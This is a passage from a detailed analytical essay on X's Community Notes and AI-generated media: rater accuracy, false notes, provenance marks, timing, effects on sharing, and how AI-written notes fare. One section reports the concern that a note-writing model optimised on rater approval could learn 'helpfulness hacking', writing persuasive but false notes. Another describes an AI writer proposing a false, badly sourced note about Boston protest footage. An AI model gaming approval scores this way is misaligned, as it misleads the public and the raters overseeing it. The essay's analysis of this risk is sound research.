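However, this protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose everyone who didn't believe the Obama recording had approved a note calling it fake. That would be 80 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans. With 20 raters from each party, the note would score 0.39, with a viewpoint score of about 0.25, well within the limit. Six more ratings in the same proportions would take the note over the threshold. This is the worst case, because some of those who didn't believe the clip may only have been unsure. Still, a 30-point gap between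 the parties isn't enough to stop a false note when half of the less sceptical party also has doubts.

Party mattered less for the fakes, and so did knowledge of politics in some of the tests. How dramatic the fake was mattered a great deal. Viewers did best on a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, which 89 per cent recognised, and worst on a short one of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about a tax plan, which only 21 per cent recognised. If 21 per cent of raters approved of a true note, it would score 0.03. Dull fakes do less harm than sensational ones, but they also give neither side a reason to check them closely.

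People can also reach the right answer for reasons that have nothing to do with authenticity. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the most-liked replies to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief that an Israeli news presenter had posted on X. Of 106 replies, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust. Distrust of the presenter made up 37 per cent of the reasons given, and the use of AI only 10.3 per cent. Some people accepted the recording as real and defended what the general appeared to say. Many of the distrustful replies would presumably have been the same if the presenter had posted a genuine recording. The sample is small and favours popular replies, but it suggests that raters may approve an "AI-generated" note without judging whether AI was used.

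### Notes that called real footage fake

The clearest documented error concerns a real photograph of a baby killed in the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. After the commentator Ben Shapiro posted it, a user ran it through an AI image detector, which labeled it fake. Thalen reports in *How an image of an Israeli baby shared by Ben Shapiro* that Shapiro's post carried a note repeating the detector's result until the note was removed. Other users then showed that the same detector flagged genuine pictures, including the profile photographs of people who had spread the accusation.

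Similar mistakes happen without AI. In the same weeks, a note on a post by Donald Trump Jr. wrongly described current footage of the Hamas attack as years old. Bellingcat's *X's Community Notes is Spreading False Information About Taylor Swift's Bodyguard* (2023) found that notes denying the bodyguard had worked beside Swift were false, since footage and photographs repeatedly show him with her between May 2022 and September 2023.

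The rule does stop some of these notes. In October 2025, a contributor proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. The note was wrong, and X never displayed it. But the Columbia Journalism Review (2025) reported that screenshots of the draft spread anyway and that Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted post on it.

These examples are too few to give a rate, and most date from the first weeks of one war, when journalists were looking for mistakes. They do show that a false note about authenticity can pass bridging even on a subject as divisive as Israel and Gaza. X is unlikely to make the opposite error and display a note that wrongly describes a fake as real, because it doesn't show notes written in defense of a post. The same rule prevents contributors from publishing a correction beneath a false "AI-generated" note, so they have to persuade enough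 raters to vote it down.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the picture

Raters who can't tell by looking whether an image is AI-generated need other evidence, preferably evidence that people on either side can check. The best evidence is usually the original source. For example, some detection tools classified a photograph of a giant display in Egypt welcoming China's president, Xi Jinping, as probably AI-generated. The fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2026) traced it to Khaled Desouki, a photographer for the news agency AFP, and found it in several outlets' coverage, which showed that it was real without anyone having to judge it by its appearance.

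Earlier copies of a picture can be just as decisive. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that a picture supposedly taken at a march on 16 May had been online since February. An earlier date shows that the caption is false, whether or not AI made the picture. Finding no earlier copies is much weaker evidence, because a new photograph has none either.

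Location is another check. When a picture of a protest in London appeared in news coverage, Annie Lab (2025) ran a reverse image search and found that a structure in the background resembled the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. This check will become less reliable as generators get better at copying real places. Wu and colleagues add that some generators can keep the same people consistent across many images, so several consistent pictures are weak evidence that an event took place.

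The remaining kind of evidence is a mark that records where a file came from. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches cryptographically signed information about how software or a camera created a file and what edits followed. Anyone can check the signature, but a screenshot, a file conversion or a platform's own processing can remove the information because it is stored separately from the pixels. Invisible watermarks such as SynthID are part of the pixels and can survive more handling. OpenAI now uses both on its images. Lead Stories used OpenAI's checking tool to find a SynthID mark in a picture that supposedly showed film stars at a barbecue in 1965 (*FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Clint Eastwood, Sophia Loren And Other Celebrities*, 2026).

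A missing mark is still only weak evidence that content wasn't AI-generated. People can run generators with downloadable weights outside any company's control, and Silverman and Mantzarlis report that companies apply metadata unevenly and platforms detect it inconsistently. Elmas cites tests in which attackers with full access to a marking system removed or forged its marks in over 80 per cent of cases. A visible logo is even weaker evidence of a clip's origin. When Annie Lab (2025) debunked a clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole, it noted that the clip's Veo logo wasn't conclusive by itself because anyone can add one.

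Positive results can mislead too. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had classified five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Because the category includes edited images, even a correct result can give readers the wrong idea. If someone used an AI tool to sharpen a genuine photograph, a contributor could accurately report the watermark from that edit and still leave readers thinking the event never happened. When the tool is wrong, every rater who runs it gets the same wrong answer, whatever their politics.

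### How far good sources solve the problem

One objection is that raters judge a note more by its sources than by the picture. They don't have to spot a fake if the note links to the original photograph or to a fact-checker who found it. Some evidence supports this. In Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample, 21 of the 49 notes on AI-generated media about the Iran war cited a fact-checking website, and American notes that cite fact-checkers reach Helpful status at well above the average rate.

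On the Reddit forum, only 3.9 per cent of the comments that gave a reason traced the media to its origin, while 70.5 per cent relied on something visible or audible. But the forum's bot mentioned origins in 20.6 per cent of its summaries of whole discussions. Elmas infers that one comment with a definitive source can settle a thread, although the study didn't test this directly. The forum forbids people from posting the answer to a challenge, which probably reduces the number who look up the source. Community Notes raters are better placed to check the origin than the forum's members, because a note starts with a link.

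If 40 people rate a true note on a typical Veo 3 clip, which 43 per cent of viewers recognise by eye, the source has to persuade about 17 of them for the note to pass, assuming the others judge by eye. For the most doubted real photograph in the table, a false note would stay hidden if four of 40 raters followed the link and rejected the note. Sources therefore protect real footage even when few raters check them, provided they show what is wrong with the note, but getting a convincing fake labelled requires many more raters to check.

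X requires notes to include a link, but the link doesn't have to prove the note's claim. In a February 2025 note in the Birdwatch Archive (2025), a contributor calls an image "digitally generated" and cites only a BBC guide to spotting fake photographs. The guide is reliable, but it isn't about that image. Another note in the Birdwatch Archive (2025), from June 2025, cites a commercial detector's score of 97 per cent. Even a high score is weak evidence, because detectors often flag genuine pictures, as the tests on noted images showed. The archive's pages don't give the status of either note.

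A source can also be sound and still mislead. A counter-note from 11 October 2023 in the Birdwatch Archive (2023) defends a video that others had marked as old. Its writer argued that the notes then rated Helpful relied on a misreading of Google's image search results or of the date on another copy of the video. Raters who followed the links would have found real search results and a real date, and could have drawn the same wrong conclusion. When a false note on an ordinary political photograph, which 36 per cent of viewers already take for AI, cites a misleading source, that source has to convince about 19 of 40 raters for the note to pass. That is a lot of raters, but they can come equally from both sides.

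## How many notes appear, how late, and what they change

Even a note with sound evidence helps only the people who see the post after X displays the note, and X never displays most notes. Mohammadi and colleagues counted 1,614,743 notes from the programme's first four years, up to January 2025, and found that 8.3 per cent had become Helpful while 87.7 per cent were still at Needs More Ratings. Laprevotte puts the overall share of Helpful notes at 9 per cent. X published 91,670 (10.7 per cent) of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The share is slightly higher for posts, which can attract several notes. Of the posts with at least one proposed note in the first four years, 13.55 per cent ever had a Helpful one. Meta has published about 6 per cent of the notes proposed on its platforms, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite.

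Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) showed in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that the share on X fell for about a year from spring 2024. Truong and colleagues put it at 13.1 per cent in March 2024 and 8.2 per cent in May 2025. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, but the average note received 35 per cent fewer ratings, which implies that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3 per cent.

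This should have lowered the share of notes that X publishes, because the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. But the share in Laprevotte's data is higher than in May 2025, perhaps because the scorer that X added in November 2025 needs fewer ratings.

### Hours after the note and hours after the post

The most widely quoted delay is an average of 26 hours. It comes from Mohammadi and colleagues, who describe it as the time between a note's creation and its Helpful status. Laprevotte repeats the figure but counts it from the post, which is a longer interval because someone has to see the post and write the note first.

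In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) measured both intervals for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025 that ended up with Helpful status.

| Interval | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| From the note's creation to Helpful status | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| From the post to its first Helpful note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |

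The 26-hour average is close to the 21.7 hours in the top row, as expected if both are measured from the note. Most notes that succeed do so within hours, but a few take days and account for most of the average, so the median in the same row is much lower. For example, if five notes take 2, 4, 6, 10 and 88 hours, the median is 6 and the average is 22.

The most useful measure of how long a misleading post usually stands uncorrected is the median time from the post, 15.3 hours. Averages measured from the post depend heavily on how many very late notes a sample contains. The table gives an average of 65.7 hours, while Mohammadi and colleagues cite studies that found 15 and 24.29 hours.

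Much of the delay comes before anyone has written a note. On health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict. The first note takes slightly longer to appear on AI-generated pictures and videos. Faster rating can therefore remove less than half of the delay. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes written later after a post took longer to become Helpful and did so less often.

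Posts spread much faster than this. Mohammadi and colleagues review work by Thomas Renault's team, who found that a post typically reaches 80 per cent of its total audience within 15 hours. In another study they cite, only 13.5 per cent of the notes that became Helpful were in place by the time the post had received half of its engagement. However, an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts found that 99.3 per cent of the misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours. Unlike notes, those replies did not need approval from people with opposing views, and readers had no particular reason to trust them.

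### What a displayed note does to sharing

During the pilot, Twitter ran an experiment that showed notes to some users and not others. Those who saw them were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the post. That figure, from 2022, measures individual reactions and not how much a note slows a post's overall spread, since each person who declines to repost also keeps the post from their followers.

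X doesn't choose at random which posts display notes, so researchers have to estimate how far a noted post would have spread without its note. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, did this using synthetic control on 40,074 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. They compared each post that displayed a note with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes X didn't display. They chose the weights so that the average gained reposts at the same pace as the noted post until its note appeared. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after that point. The estimate would be too high if something else, such as a news report debunking the claim, slowed the post at the same moment.

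Reposts after the note were 45.7 per cent lower than in the comparison, but over the post's whole life they were 11.4 per cent lower. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about a quarter of the expected reposts were still to come when the note appeared. Renault's team similarly estimated that a fifth of the audience remains after 15 hours. Notes work well on the people they reach, but most of a post's readers have already seen it by the time a note appears.

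Slaughter and colleagues found that notes had larger effects on posts with pictures or video than on text-only posts, even after accounting for media posts' greater popularity. This is encouraging for notes on synthetic images. Notes cut the later growth in reposts by 55.1 per cent on right-leaning posts and 41.8 per cent on left-leaning ones, although earlier research had suggested that notes on right-leaning posts would be less effective. Some very late notes seemed to do harm by drawing attention to posts that people had stopped sharing.

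*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024; revised version in *Nature Communications*, 2026) found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent on average. It likewise found that notes work better when X shows them earlier, and slightly less well on posts from influential accounts. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein, Warren and colleagues find it curious that the 2024 paper's team found, in a separate study, that the programme had no effect on engagement with misinformation.

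The two results are compatible. The 61 per cent drop is for posts that have a note, while the other study looked at misleading posts generally when Twitter rolled out the programme, and most of those posts never got a note. Suppose 13.55 per cent of posts with a proposed note get a displayed one, and each of those loses 11.4 per cent of its reposts. The whole group then loses about 1.5 per cent of its reposts, which would be hard to detect. The loss would be larger if the posts that get notes are also the most popular.

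*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in how much corrected users posted or in how much of it was misleading. Accounts that had repeatedly received notes that stayed at Needs More Ratings posted more after a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that displayed notes raise anger in replies by 13.2 per cent and moral outrage by 16.0 per cent, though those replies may be aimed at the post's author as much as at the note.

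### Whether notes on AI-generated images change belief

There is less evidence on how notes affect beliefs. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that the data are insufficient to tell whether notes counter misinformation, although they cite studies in which readers trusted notes more than bare warning labels.

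In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (2025), Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested community notes on AI-generated images. They made ten images with Grok to support false claims, five about climate change and five about immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another showed refugees pitching tents in a public park. In April 2025, they showed each of 1,018 people, a representative sample of the Dutch population, one of the images in a mock social media post for at least 12 seconds. The post had an AI label, a fact-checkers' label, a community note or none of these. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how credible the image was and how strongly they agreed that the event had happened.

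| Label on the post | Credibility of the image | Agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

Average credibility and agreement were lower with labels, and lowest with the community note, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.069 for credibility and 0.14 for agreement). On climate change, none of the labels did better than having no label. On immigration, the community note lowered agreement with the false claim from 3.31 to 2.56, a statistically significant drop. Its effect on the image's credibility was strongest among people with strong anti-immigration views, who were the most inclined to believe the claim and so had the most room to change their minds.

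I would be wary of reading much into the immigration result, 

since it comes from half the sample and is one of many comparisons. The design probably also undersold real notes. To keep the conditions comparable, the researchers gave every label the same wording, that the photo was made with AI and the claim was misleading, and changed only who was said to have determined it. A real note would usually give a reason and a source. The experiment therefore tests whether people trust "readers" more than fact-checkers or an AI system, and leaves out the evidence that a good note would supply. Participants also doubted the claims to begin with (3.07 out of 7 without any label), which left little belief to remove.

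### One note on many copies

People often repost a striking fake as a new post, and an ordinary note on the original doesn't appear on the new post. If a contributor marks a note as being about the picture or video itself, it also appears on matching copies. These include both recent and future copies, according to the announcement reproduced in International Business Times' *Twitter tests Community Notes for images, videos as company value tumbles*.

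Matching matters most for delay. Suppose a fake picture gets a Helpful note 15 hours after somebody first posts it, and another account posts the same picture five hours after the note appears. Without matching, the second post needs its own writer and raters, and most of its readers will have seen it before they finish. With matching, it has the note almost from the start. If a note cuts reposts by 45.7 per cent from the moment it appears, the copy would lose nearly that share of its lifetime reposts, compared with 11.4 per cent for a typical noted post. This estimate is rough because Slaughter and colleagues measured posts that had already been circulating for some time.

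Matching suits AI-generated media better than miscaptioned media because a note saying that a picture is synthetic is true wherever the picture appears, though it may be unnecessary under a post that already says so. If a note says that a photograph shows a different war, matching can attach it to a post that captions the photograph correctly, where the note is wrong or confusing.

Meta is more cautious and adds a note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app only if enough contributors agree that the note belongs there. This should prevent some bad matches but takes longer. Neither company's system adds notes to posts on other platforms. *Community Notes Across Platforms* describes a search of Bluesky, over two weeks in May and June, for posts repeating claims that notes on X had already addressed. Some of these posts appeared after the note on X had become Helpful, so a shared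 system could have corrected them immediately. Others appeared earlier and would have needed the note added afterwards.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposal is meant to shorten the rating stage by using the ratings that contributors already give. Instead of applying the fixed threshold of 0.40, X would publish a note if its ratings were stronger than those of notes already published.

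The rule describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint axis: total support, total opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters far from the centre. A rating counts as support by the amount it exceeds that rater's usual level, and as opposition by the amount it falls short, up to a cap. One note beats another if, on each side, it has at least as much support, at least as many raters of both kinds and no more opposition. A note with support of 5 on the left and 2 on the right therefore doesn't beat a published note with 3 on each, because heavy support from one side can't make up for weakness on the other.

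A note qualifies if it beats at least five notes that X rated Helpful and no note that X rated Not Helpful beats it. Its total support must also be at least the equivalent of about eight typical ratings. It must still meet these conditions after the software adds one imaginary objection of maximum weight to either side. Unlike X's formula, this rule never lets an approving rating disqualify a note.

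Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public ratings in order for the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 105,019 of them, including 75.4 per cent of the notes that X had published. Laprevotte then compared quality using population-sampled ratings that the rule had not used.

| Notes published by | Number | Helpful share of population-sampled ratings |
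|---|---|---|
| Both X and the rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| The rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

If X kept its own decisions and also published the notes that the rule selects, it would publish 39.2 per cent more notes. Randomly chosen contributors like these additions about as much as the notes that only X chose, and X eventually rated just 31 of the additions Not Helpful. However, of the additions that the rule admitted before their status locked, 34.1 per cent no longer qualified on the ratings they had when it locked. If X rechecked the additions until their status locked, 22,351 would remain, with a helpful share of 91.0 per cent.

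For notes that both the rule and X published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours earlier, after Laprevotte allowed 65 minutes for X's processing and holding time. That gain is small compared with the median wait of 15.3 hours from post to note. The average gain was larger, at 9.3 hours, because the rule helps most with the notes that X takes longest to publish.

The rule also creates a security risk. In Laprevotte's simulations, adding it to X's main scorer made it harder for a single established account to suppress a published note, but five such accounts could get 17.7 per cent of the pending notes they targeted published, up from 4.0 per cent without the rule.

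An offline replay can't show what would have happened after the rule published a note. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumps by 39.3 per cent when X displays a note, and that people who usually disagree with its writer become more negative. X never displayed the 35,945 extra notes, so nobody knows how many would have kept their support or whether readers would have shared the posts less. The test measures approval by randomly chosen contributors, who can also be fooled by a good fake. The rule would also carry over X's mistakes, because a bad note that X published on thin evidence becomes a precedent for others.

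### What a missing note tells a reader

When a post shows no note, readers who aren't contributors can't tell whether nobody has examined it, a proposed note is waiting for ratings, the two sides dispute a note, or X displayed a note and then withdrew it. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, the post with the most proposed notes is Donald Trump's mugshot post of August 2023. None of its 90 notes became Helpful, so to the public it looks the same as a post with no proposed notes.

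Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of a note disappearing were about 26 per cent lower for posts with pictures or video. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers. A missing note under a prominent politician's post is therefore especially weak evidence that the post is accurate.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that X had published a note on 13.9 per cent of posts where at least one contributor had said no note was needed, but on only 4.9 per cent of posts without such an objection. The likeliest reason is that disputed posts attract more attention and so more raters, which makes the absence of a note even less informative on an obscure post.

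A missing note should change a reader's mind very little about whether a post is false. Suppose that 20 of every 100 posts on some subject are false, and that X eventually displays notes on 2 of those 20 and on no true posts. Of the 98 posts without a note, 18 are false, or 18.4 per cent, barely below the original 20 per cent. In the first 15 hours, when only about half of the notes have appeared, the false share of posts without notes is 19.2 per cent. Even if X put notes on 29 per cent of the false posts, roughly the rate for AI-generated videos that contributors had already written notes about, the share would be about 15 per cent.

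Readers may still take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* that people judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate when other false headlines had warnings than when none did. The Amsterdam experiment can't show whether community notes have the same effect, because each participant saw only one post. Pennycook and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they marked some true headlines as verified, since a missing warning no longer suggested that a headline had been checked and found true. X has no equivalent mark, because it doesn't display the notes in which contributors say that a post is accurate.

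## How notes written by AI fare with human raters

AI can write more notes than volunteers can and start sooner, so it might reduce both the shortage of notes and the delay. Human raters still decide which notes appear. Studies of how they rate AI-written notes rely mostly on X's public ratings, which measure approval much better than accuracy.

### From a flagged post to a rated note

To run an AI writer, a developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a contributor. According to Miller and colleagues, the account first submits practice notes, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95 per cent must have links that open, and at least 98 per cent must pass a filter for abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings, also predicts how raters would receive each note, based on whether it addresses the post's claim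 and avoids opinion. Of 65 accounts that had started this process by June 2026, 32 later published notes for rating.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true. The link check only confirms that the linked page opens, so a note can pass even if that page has nothing to do with its claim.

AI writers can only write notes on posts from lists that users have flagged by requesting a note or, less directly, by asking Grok whether a post is true, while people can write a note on any post. The shortest list holds about 430 posts a day, each flagged by several people, and the longest holds about 24,000, which need only one indirect sign. Because requests take time to build up, the median post is more than ten hours old when it reaches the shortest list, compared with about three hours for the longest.

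X also limits how many notes an AI writer can publish each day, based on how people rated its earlier notes. The writer's score is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by the number it wrote, leaving out most of those that few people rated. A writer that scores 10 per cent can publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20 per cent can publish 500. If eight of its last ten verdicts were Not Helpful, the limit falls to two a day.

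### The case for AI writers and its risks

Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, before X admitted its first AI writer. Three of them work on Community Notes at X. They argue that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, so AI can draft notes without damaging that trust as long as only people rate them. Language models can quickly gather widely available information and cover obscure claims that volunteers don't get to. People are better at breaking news, specialist subjects and judging how readers will understand a post. With all notes in one pool, raters can pick whichever is best.

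Ratings could also be used to train the models that write notes. Li and colleagues propose a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, in which one model learns to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft. Software would combine these predictions into an expected note score, and the writing model would learn to raise that score.

Li and colleagues also see risks in having AI write notes. If helpfulness doesn't perfectly match accuracy, a model that learns to raise its score may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also warn that people may lose interest in writing notes, that notes may converge on one bland style, and that the volume may overwhelm raters. They suggest giving raters AI tools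 that argue for and against a note, reusing approved notes on similar posts, and screening out near-duplicates.

X has since built several parts of this plan, most of which help its own Community Writer win approval. One filter compares each draft with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures and rejects drafts that repeat a failure. Another component checks ratings every minute and can withdraw a poorly rated note after only three ratings.

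### Why the display rates point in opposite directions

The R Street Institute analysed all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27 AI accounts that X had enrolled, 24 had written a total of 31,464 notes. X displayed 18.0 per cent of these, compared with 8.9 per cent of notes by people. On political subjects, it displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes and 5.7 per cent of human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8 per cent of AI notes were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5 per cent of human ones. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found a smaller gap in notes from February to early May 2026, when X displayed 14.1 per cent of AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones.

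These comparisons favour AI writers for reasons unrelated to how well they write. In R Street's data, 17.6 per cent of the human notes marked a post as not misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Without them, the human rate rises from 8.9 to about 10.9 per cent. People also write about posts that hardly anyone sees, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already asked about.

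The "human" group probably includes some automated notes too, because R Street classified as AI only the accounts that joined through the official interface. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a bot outside that interface that had posted more than 50,000 notes in a year warning about deceptive websites.

To account for the difference in posts, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system wrote no note for 29.0 per cent of posts because they didn't seem misleading, and none for another 6.9 per cent because it lacked evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about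 half of those posts, and the two sets of notes received 108,169 usable ratings.

Raters preferred the AI notes. Those at the political centre rated them 0.104 higher on average, with "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, the advantage was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Bridging requires support from both sides, so this advantage helps a note less than the average suggests.

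The advantage also looks smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0 per cent of these cases, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8 per cent, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2 per cent.

Even so, X displayed only 13.1 per cent of the AI notes, against 18.0 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. AI writers must wait until enough users flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0 per cent of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, with a median of 22 for AI notes and 51 for human ones, so shrinkage lowers their scores more. With the constants from the earlier example, a note with 22 ratings needs about 73 per cent approval on both sides to reach a score of 0.40, while one with 51 needs about 64 per cent.

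The table shows how the gap changes with the comparison.

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| The same, without human notes that defend a post | 18.0% | 10.9% |
| All notes, February to early May 2026 (De and colleagues) | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
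| Notes on the same posts with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes on the same posts written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Most of the reversal comes from the human rate, which doubles from 8.9 to 18.0 per cent on posts that users had flagged and an AI writer had judged worth correcting. A note is more likely to be shown on these posts, whoever writes it. This favours AI writers in R Street's comparison but not in Li and Bakker's, which puts the AI writer at a disadvantage because it arrives late.

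The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison, and neither shows a clear difference. However, notes that attract 30 ratings are not a random selection, and only 190 AI notes had a human note written within an hour. The results suggest that this AI writer did about as well as people at getting notes displayed when its notes had similar exposure. Only 1.1 per cent of its notes became Not Helpful, compared with 4.1 per cent of human notes.

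Other AI writers may do better or worse. In R Street's data, more than 86 per cent of verdicts were Helpful for each of the seven that wrote the most notes, but the shares for two that wrote fewer were only 31.6 and 46.2 per cent.

### Since March 2026

R Street found that AI writers produced 13.9 per cent of displayed notes up to March. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of displayed notes, the news site Indicator reported. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed notes in June, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's.

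Part of this success comes from choosing posts well. Before writing, the software predicts whether a post is likely to get a Helpful note, and on the longest list it skips about 83 per cent of posts. This filter also removes some good candidates. The longest list contained 73.4 per cent of the posts on which a human note became Helpful, but 55.8 per cent were left after the filter.

Deleting notes can also make a writer look better. R Street's verdict measure counts only Helpful and Not Helpful notes, so a poor note deleted before its verdict doesn't lower the score. Miller and colleagues avoid this by counting deleted notes as low quality. The Community Writer still had the highest rate of Helpful notes in their comparison of notes with enough ratings to judge.

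AI notes have not overwhelmed raters as Li and colleagues feared, at least by these measures. R Street calculated that AI notes received 304 ratings for each one displayed, compared with 908 for notes written by people. In June, the Community Writer's notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings. But in R Street's data, raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which would have taken them about 6,900 hours at a minute and a half each. Some of these notes were accurate replies to jokes. One corrected the origin of a meme character in a post that was only making a pop-culture reference.

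It is harder to tell whether people are writing less. When X launched the scheme, it presented AI writers as helping people, not replacing them, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. The number of human notes stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month through March 2026. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes rose 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026, and they describe AI writing as adding to human writing.

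Their figures suggest a small decline, though. For every 100 notes X displayed each day before the launch, it displayed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still wrote 52 per cent of them, as it did in June, other writers, some of them also AI, wrote about 89. People may have written fewer successful notes for reasons unrelated to AI, and the June share may not have held.

On 42 per cent of posts with a Helpful note in June, only AI writers had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Without the AI notes, some of these posts would have had no note, but people might have written notes for others.

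Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored better than the first drafts, but only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes became Helpful. They had a median of five raters, against 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each revision has to collect ratings again, and only 40.9 per cent of those who rated a first version came back for the second. Still, about three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so these may have been harder posts.

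### Posts about AI-generated content

R Street found the label "manipulated media" on 39.4 per cent of AI notes and 13.3 per cent of human ones, the largest difference in how AI and human writers classified posts. R Street suggests that AI has a natural advantage in detecting synthetic or altered images.

The label records only what the writer thought was wrong with the post. AI writers also tick more boxes in general than people do, including "missing important context" (80.3 against 59.5 per cent) and "factual error" (67.9 against 58.1). They may see more suspicious pictures and videos because users ask about them. Li and Bakker found video in 49.1 per cent of the English-language posts noted only by their AI writer, against 26.4 per cent of those noted only by people.

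Li and Bakker's ratings don't support the idea of a natural advantage. Their AI writer's rating advantage over people was largest on health and medicine, at 0.170, and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, at 0.145. On posts about AI-generated content, the advantage was 0.031, with a standard error of 0.038, so it could easily be zero. Among those posts that had both AI and human notes, it fell to 0.016.

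This result is important for synthetic media, but the published percentages imply that it comes from only about 70 posts. An advantage of 0.10, the overall average, is near the edge of the estimate's range of uncertainty. The result shows only that this writer's usual advantage was small or absent on this subject, not that AI notes are worse than human ones.

The most likely reason is a shortage of sources. If a post makes a false claim about a vaccine, an AI writer can find health agency pages and news reports that address it and summarise them well. But there may be nothing published about a picture generated an hour ago, in which case the writer has to judge the picture itself. Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search and SynthID checks, which their system lacked.

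The results for posts that the AI writer skipped for lack of evidence are consistent with this. People later proposed a note on 45 per cent of these posts overall, but on 73 per cent of those about AI-generated content. They may have noticed a visual flaw or recognised the original, although the notes they proposed weren't necessarily correct.

Alternatively, people may already write good notes on this subject, leaving AI less room to do better. In the CONVEX data, raters agreed relatively easily on notes about AI-generated videos. It is unclear from Li and Bakker's results whether the AI wrote weak notes or competed with strong human ones.

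The Community Writer has more tools for checking images than Li and Bakker's system did. One of its filters compares screenshots of the post, including several frames from any video, with screenshots of the pages that the note cites. If a note claims that a picture comes from another event, the cited page must contain the same picture. This is a sensible test for miscaptioned media, but a wholly generated picture usually has no original to find. Miller and colleagues don't report the Community Writer's results on generated media separately, so it's unclear whether the newer system has closed the gap.

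### The Boston footage

An AI writer proposed the note that wrongly dated MSNBC's footage of a Boston protest to 2017. The draft, shown in a screenshot reproduced by Lead Stories, acknowledges that the real "No Kings" rally on 18 October 2025 was large. BBC Verify, quoted by The Alaska Current (2025), reported that the note linked to three pages about protests in 2017, none of which supported the claim that the footage was old.

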